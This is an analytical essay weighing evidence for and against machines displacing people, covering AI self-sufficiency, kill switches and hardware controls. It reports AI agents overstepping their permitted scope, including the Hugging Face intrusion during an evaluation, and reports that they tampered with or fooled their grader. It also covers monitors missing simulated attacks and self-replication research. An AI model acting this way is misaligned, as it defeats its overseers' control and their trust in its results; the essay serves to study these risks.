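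The explanation is plausible, though Kulveit offers examples rather than measurements. The same discomfort can also produce other beliefs. A worried engineer might tell himself that the risk is small or that he is making AI safer than his competitors would. Kulveit's account also does little to explain why Burhoe, a theologian who did not build computers, found meaning in being their ancestor.

Even a complete explanation of why people hold a belief would not show that it was false. Fear may lead a man who finds a lump to believe that it is harmless, but only a biopsy can show whether he is right. If holding a belief for comfort refuted it, the belief that human beings are irreplaceable would also be refuted, since it comforts nearly everybody. Shiller uses the same kind of argument against opponents of his thesis when he attributes their resistance to attachment to their own existence.

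A belief's origin can reduce how much other people's agreement counts as evidence for it. If AI developers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, then hearing it from a hundred of them is not much better evidence than hearing it from one. The same applies to agreement among indignant defenders of humanity.

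## What would count as evidence for or against displacement

Agreement among AI developers is weak evidence that machines will displace people. Better evidence would be events that are likely if machines are displacing people and unlikely otherwise.

### Displacement and its rivals

Two rival views also fit much of what AI systems do today. Boudry defends the domestication view, that machines may far surpass people but people will still choose which machines to keep and what they are for. Farrell and colleagues hold the tool view, that AI, like print, is a means of using what other people have written and learned. An observation supports displacement only if it is more likely under displacement than under these rival views.

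Suppose a woman gives each of the three views a one-in-three chance of being right about the next twenty years. She then estimates how likely certain events would be if each view were right. The percentages below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Event | Likelihood under displacement | Under domestication | Under the tool view | Her chance of displacement after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
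| An AI system doubles the best score on a hard test | 95% | 95% | 90% | 34% |
| AI systems and robots do all the work of supplying power, chips and repairs, and their owners can stop them | 30% | 20% | 2% | 58% |
| AI systems secure power, chips and repairs without people's work or permission | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 93% |

Because she starts with equal chances, she gets the last column by dividing the likelihood under displacement by the sum of the three likelihoods. The better test score barely changes her mind, since she would expect it under all three views. She also can't count each new record as separate evidence, because the same trend produces them all.

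Full automation would count against the tool view but much less against domestication, because obedient machines could run a mine just as well as disobedient ones. Machines that supplied themselves against people's wishes would be hard to reconcile with either view. If twenty years passed without this happening, her estimate of the chance of displacement would fall only from 33 to 29 per cent, because people could lose their leading place in other ways.

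### What machines still need from people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a milestone that makes this kind of independence easier to recognise. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. The systems would have to maintain power stations and data centres and replace whatever wore out. At first they might multiply by rewriting their programs to run on less hardware, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house them.

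The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy once argued at a meeting that computers would evolve to succeed humans. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a biologist objects that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how far off such independence is. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things that are hard to write down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies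 have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand, and that a capable enough system could learn the rest by trial and error.

The limitations of current robots are a further obstacle. Cotra says manufacturers make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not yet very useful. She mainly blames their software, while Lee points to clumsy hands, short battery life and parts that wear out. If factories make 10,000 this year and double their output every year, there will be about 10 million robots after ten years, provided they all keep working. If each one breaks down for good after a week, the number in working order will not reach 10 million until the seventeenth year, when factories will be making more than 600 million a year. Poor durability would therefore delay a robot workforce by several years and make it very expensive.

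Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and people to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. Because these tasks are scattered, they require many people. If only a person can free a jammed conveyor in a Chilean mine, somebody has to be at that mine.

Machines could also become less dependent on people in stages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a transition in which AI systems design the first sophisticated robots and direct the people who help build them, until industry can grow without human labour. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) presents a scenario in which machine-run industry in space relies on supplies from Earth at first but needs fewer over time.

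Nobody has measured how close machines are to sustaining themselves without people. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the present AI population. She wants someone to map the whole chain of production, from mines to power plants, and record what people and robots each do. Repeating this every year would reveal much more about displacement than another set of AI test scores.

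People could lose control long before machines stopped needing human workers. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI system makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry them out. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse. Cotra points out that if machines needed only hundreds or thousands of people, they could coerce them or find willing helpers, even if everyone else refused.

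### Ownership and the off switch

Machines also depend on people legally. Companies and governments own the data centres and sign the electricity contracts, and an AI system generally cannot own anything. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how this could matter less if an agent earned money from digital work and spent it on its own computing, with no human sponsor. The agent would still need people to repair the computers it rented, but they would be working for a paying customer and might not know that the customer was a machine.

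Legal ownership protects people only while the law constrains machines. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), even a much bigger economy would give AI no reason to provide for people once it neither needed them nor cared about them. The paper also accepts that people would keep what they had if laws still bound the machines after people had lost their leverage. Evidence that AI systems obeyed laws they could safely break would therefore count against displacement, although it would be hard to tell whether they obeyed because they expected to be caught.

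An unplanned test of whether AI models can be switched off took place in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, wherever they were, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that complying meant disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that the company had done so. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

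People were able to withdraw two of the most capable models within about a day, and customers managed without them for at least two weeks. Both rival hypotheses predict this, but so does displacement in its early stages, so one successful withdrawal is weak evidence. A series of withdrawals would be more useful because it would show whether governments became more reluctant to order them as hospitals and power companies came to rely on the models.

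The company that had to carry out the June order also cooperated. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a powerful system may run on many computers, so unplugging one would not stop it. Companies therefore try to detect trouble early. At OpenAI, staff who receive an alarm about an agent must pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

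Anthropic tested its AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. The company had specially designed these attacks, so the results don't show how often monitors would miss ordinary misbehaviour. They still matter because an off switch is of little use if nobody notices the misbehaviour.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, a bill he and fellow congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced to make off switches compulsory. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government could order a shutdown if, for example, unintended AI behaviour killed at least ten people or a system sabotaged an instruction to stop. The company would have to carry out the order itself. The bill covers only systems that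 cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year, so it would do little about a stray copy on computers that no such company operates. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified.

Stopping stray copies would require control over hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence, though Axios notes that existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that authorities would first need to know where the chips are. The share of advanced chips whose location governments can confirm would be a simple measure of how much control they have.

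### What the incidents of 2026 show

Several times in 2026, AI agents acted on outside systems without authorisation. The best-known case was the July attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out during an OpenAI evaluation. Lo and Zhao report that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found smaller cases when it reviewed 122 test runs across seven models. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that agents took 19 actions outside their permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. The most serious was an attempt to tamper with a real open-source software project. The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters against misuse, so the rate of about 8 per cent of runs does not apply to ordinary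 use.

These incidents are good evidence that instructions and barriers do not reliably keep present agents within their task. It is much less clear whether they support displacement. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who sees the Hugging Face attack as the work of a system that was "directed to do something, and then did it", which fits the tool view. On the domestication view, the agents resemble a sheepdog that squeezes under a fence to round up the neighbour's sheep. Thierer is right that agents pursuing a high score need no purposes of their own, but nobody directed these agents to attack Hugging Face, and few tools find their own way round a barrier.

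If the woman thought such incidents had an 80 per cent chance of happening under displacement, 50 per cent under domestication and 40 per cent under the tool view, they would raise her estimate of the chance of displacement from 33 to 47 per cent. If she thought any powerful new software was bound to cause such accidents, and put the figures at 70, 65 and 65 per cent, her estimate would rise only to 35 per cent. Much of the public argument about the incidents is in effect about which set of figures is more reasonable.

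The incidents are not evidence that the agents can maintain themselves. An agent that can break into a company's computers may be unable to replace a failed cooling pump, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on resources that OpenAI provided. It would be much stronger evidence if copies of an agent paid for their own computing and survived repeated, determined attempts to remove them.

### When a system could become a lineage

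Rana and Singh, who work in medical research in India, want regulators to watch for the conditions that would make such survival possible. In July 2026 they proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties in an AI system and the software around it:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances.
- Changes to its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
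- It can produce variants, for example by rewriting or retraining itself.
- Some variants do better than others, because of test scores, sales or success in evading control.
- It can act on its surroundings through web browsers, cloud services or robots.

In a recent experimental system, Continual Harness, an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run. A company's ordinary chatbot also does most of this if the engineers' work counts as part of the system. An assessor would therefore have to check which steps can happen without anyone's approval.

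Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of changes to instructions, memories and added weights. Their proposal would also ban releasing any system that could acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. Developers would sign each variant so they could revoke it later, and would test whether the system still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

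These rules would produce the records needed to tell breeding from uncontrolled evolution. Rana and Singh call them thresholds, but most are prohibitions with no numbers attached. One could measure the average number of lasting copies that each unauthorised copy makes before people remove it. Suppose each copy makes three attempts and one in five succeeds, for an average of 0.6. A thousand copies would dwindle to about six after ten generations. If two in five attempts succeeded, the average would be 1.2 and the thousand would grow to about 6,200. An improvement that looked modest in a laboratory could turn an outbreak that would die out into one that spreads.

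Researchers already measure some of the abilities involved. *RepliBench* tested five leading models from 2025 on 86 tasks related to self-copying and found no credible threat at the time. The models succeeded at many separate steps and were improving quickly, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some firms require of new customers and to set up copies that would last. However, in one of the self-copying studies that Müller and colleagues cite, the systems needed no explicit prompting. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* now tracks simplified self-replication over time.

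### The evidence on each premise

Burhoe's premises need different kinds of evidence, and the evidence so far does not favour them equally.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it | Which way the evidence leans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human values are goals that people carry in genes, culture and brains | Studies that trace what people pursue to inheritance, upbringing and experience | Values that guide people but have no source in any of the three | In favour, as a description of what people pursue. No observation can show that values are nothing more |
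| 2. Machines can pursue goals, and copy and improve themselves | Systems that copy, repair and improve themselves with no human work | Years in which copying and improvement stop whenever people stop helping | In favour for goals and for copying software, against for repair and manufacture |
| 3. Machines adapt faster than people and cultures | Systems in use that adjust to a change sooner than people in the same job, without engineers | Progress that slows sharply when engineers step back | In favour for mathematics and programming, with engineers' help. Unmeasured for most other work |
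| 4. Whatever adapts faster takes the leading place | Fast-adapting systems that keep resources or authority when people try to take them back | Many cases in which people correct or withdraw such systems at little cost | Against so far, though the 2026 incidents are a warning |
| 5. Human culture cannot change fast enough to keep a role for people | Repeated failures to restore roles that people want, despite time and a known remedy | More cases like professional Go, including some outside games | Mixed. Go players adapted within months, while legislation takes years |

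Premise 4 has the weakest support and is the hardest to test safely, because the clearest evidence for it would be a failed attempt to regain control.

### Sixty years of forecasts

Forecasts of displacement have a poor record on dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 machines still could not reliably recognise a cup on a table. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about four decades.

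Citing Simon, Burhoe suggested that computers might move ahead of people within a few decades. Elsewhere in the same paper he wrote, more cautiously, that humanity might lose its place at the forefront of life in perhaps a thousand or a hundred years, and conceivably, though not probably, sooner. His main estimate therefore cannot be proved wrong before 2071.

Burhoe's condition was that computers become as independent of people as synthetic food might make people of plants. Chemists can make many nutrients from scratch, but more than fifty years later people still live almost entirely on plants and on animals that eat plants. A technology can therefore make independence possible without anyone finding it worthwhile.

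In *Mind Children*, Moravec put the processing power of a human brain at about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to match it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, and a graphics card that cost less than $1,000 did so in 2017. He also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. His hardware forecasts were too cautious, but few people in 2026 have a robot that can tidy a kitchen.

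Sceptics have made equally bad predictions. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go, but it took only 19. These cases suggest that people are bad at predicting when such events will happen and can guess too early or too late, so Simon's failure is more a reason to distrust precise dates than to dismiss displacement.

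Current forecasts differ widely. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening, and his median estimate is fifty years. He remembers writing that delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, because they worked well and people found them useful. Six years later, the company that made them was much bigger, but the robots were not everywhere.

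If self-sufficient AI exists by 2036, that will be stronger evidence for Cotra's forecast than its absence would be for Lee's. Suppose Cotra puts the chance at 55 per cent and Lee puts it at 5. Its existence by then would be 11 times as likely on her view as on his, while its absence would be only about twice as likely on his view as on hers. Ten years without it would therefore favour Lee but leave the matter far from settled.

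Cotra and Lee largely agree about what to watch before then. Both would look at how many humanoid robots are being made, and at the robots' dexterity, price and ease of repair. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years. Lee would expect an earlier one if the number of humanoid robots grew quickly, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. They disagree about specialised robots. Cotra would count any automation of chip factories and power plants as progress towards self-sufficiency, whereas Lee thinks specialised machines would still leave people doing an essential share of the work.

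### Late signs and missing dates

Gradual displacement is especially hard to detect because its early stages look like success. A hospital that lets an AI system schedule its operations may treat more patients and have happier staff, as the domestication view predicts. The difference between domestication and displacement might show only years later, when the managers wanted to change the system's priorities and found that nobody still knew how to run the hospital without it. Similarly, Cotra thinks there may be a period when people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and no one is sure whether machines could manage without them.

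People could test for such changes. Hospitals test their backup generators before the power fails, and they could also run a ward without AI for a day and record what stopped working. Dependence alone would not distinguish displacement from the tool view, since hospitals already depend on electricity. A better test would be to order a large change in a system's goals, then check whether it happened and how difficult it was. If changing goals became harder every year, people would have a warning while they could still act.

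A claim with no date raises a different problem. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offers little evidence that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer. Whatever the book's merits, the claim that machines will displace people eventually can never be disproved, because a defender can always ask for more time. The opposite claim, that machines will never displace people, could be disproved in any year, but no number of years without displacement would prove it.

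If a forecast says when displacement should happen, time passing without it is evidence against the forecast. Suppose someone thinks displacement has a 50 per cent chance of ever happening, and spreads that chance evenly over the next 50 years. If it hasn't happened after 25 years, he should lower his estimate to 33 per cent, and after 49 years to about 2 per cent. If he spreads the same chance over Burhoe's thousand years, 25 years without displacement lowers his estimate only from 50 to 49.4 per cent. His initial estimate is the same in both cases, but with the longer period, 25 years of waiting provides almost no evidence against it.

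Intermediate predictions would give a faster test. Suppose AI now needs 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess, and a forecaster expects it to need fewer than a thousand in ten years. If the decline is steady, the number has to halve about every eight months, so it should be below 4 million after two years. If a careful count still showed 30 million at that point, the forecaster would have to accept a later date or explain why the number would fall suddenly. Cotra allows for a sudden fall, since superhuman systems might invent tiny machines that copy themselves from common materials. Anyone who relies on that possibility would need to name an earlier sign of it, such as a laboratory prototype, or the forecast could not be tested until its final year.
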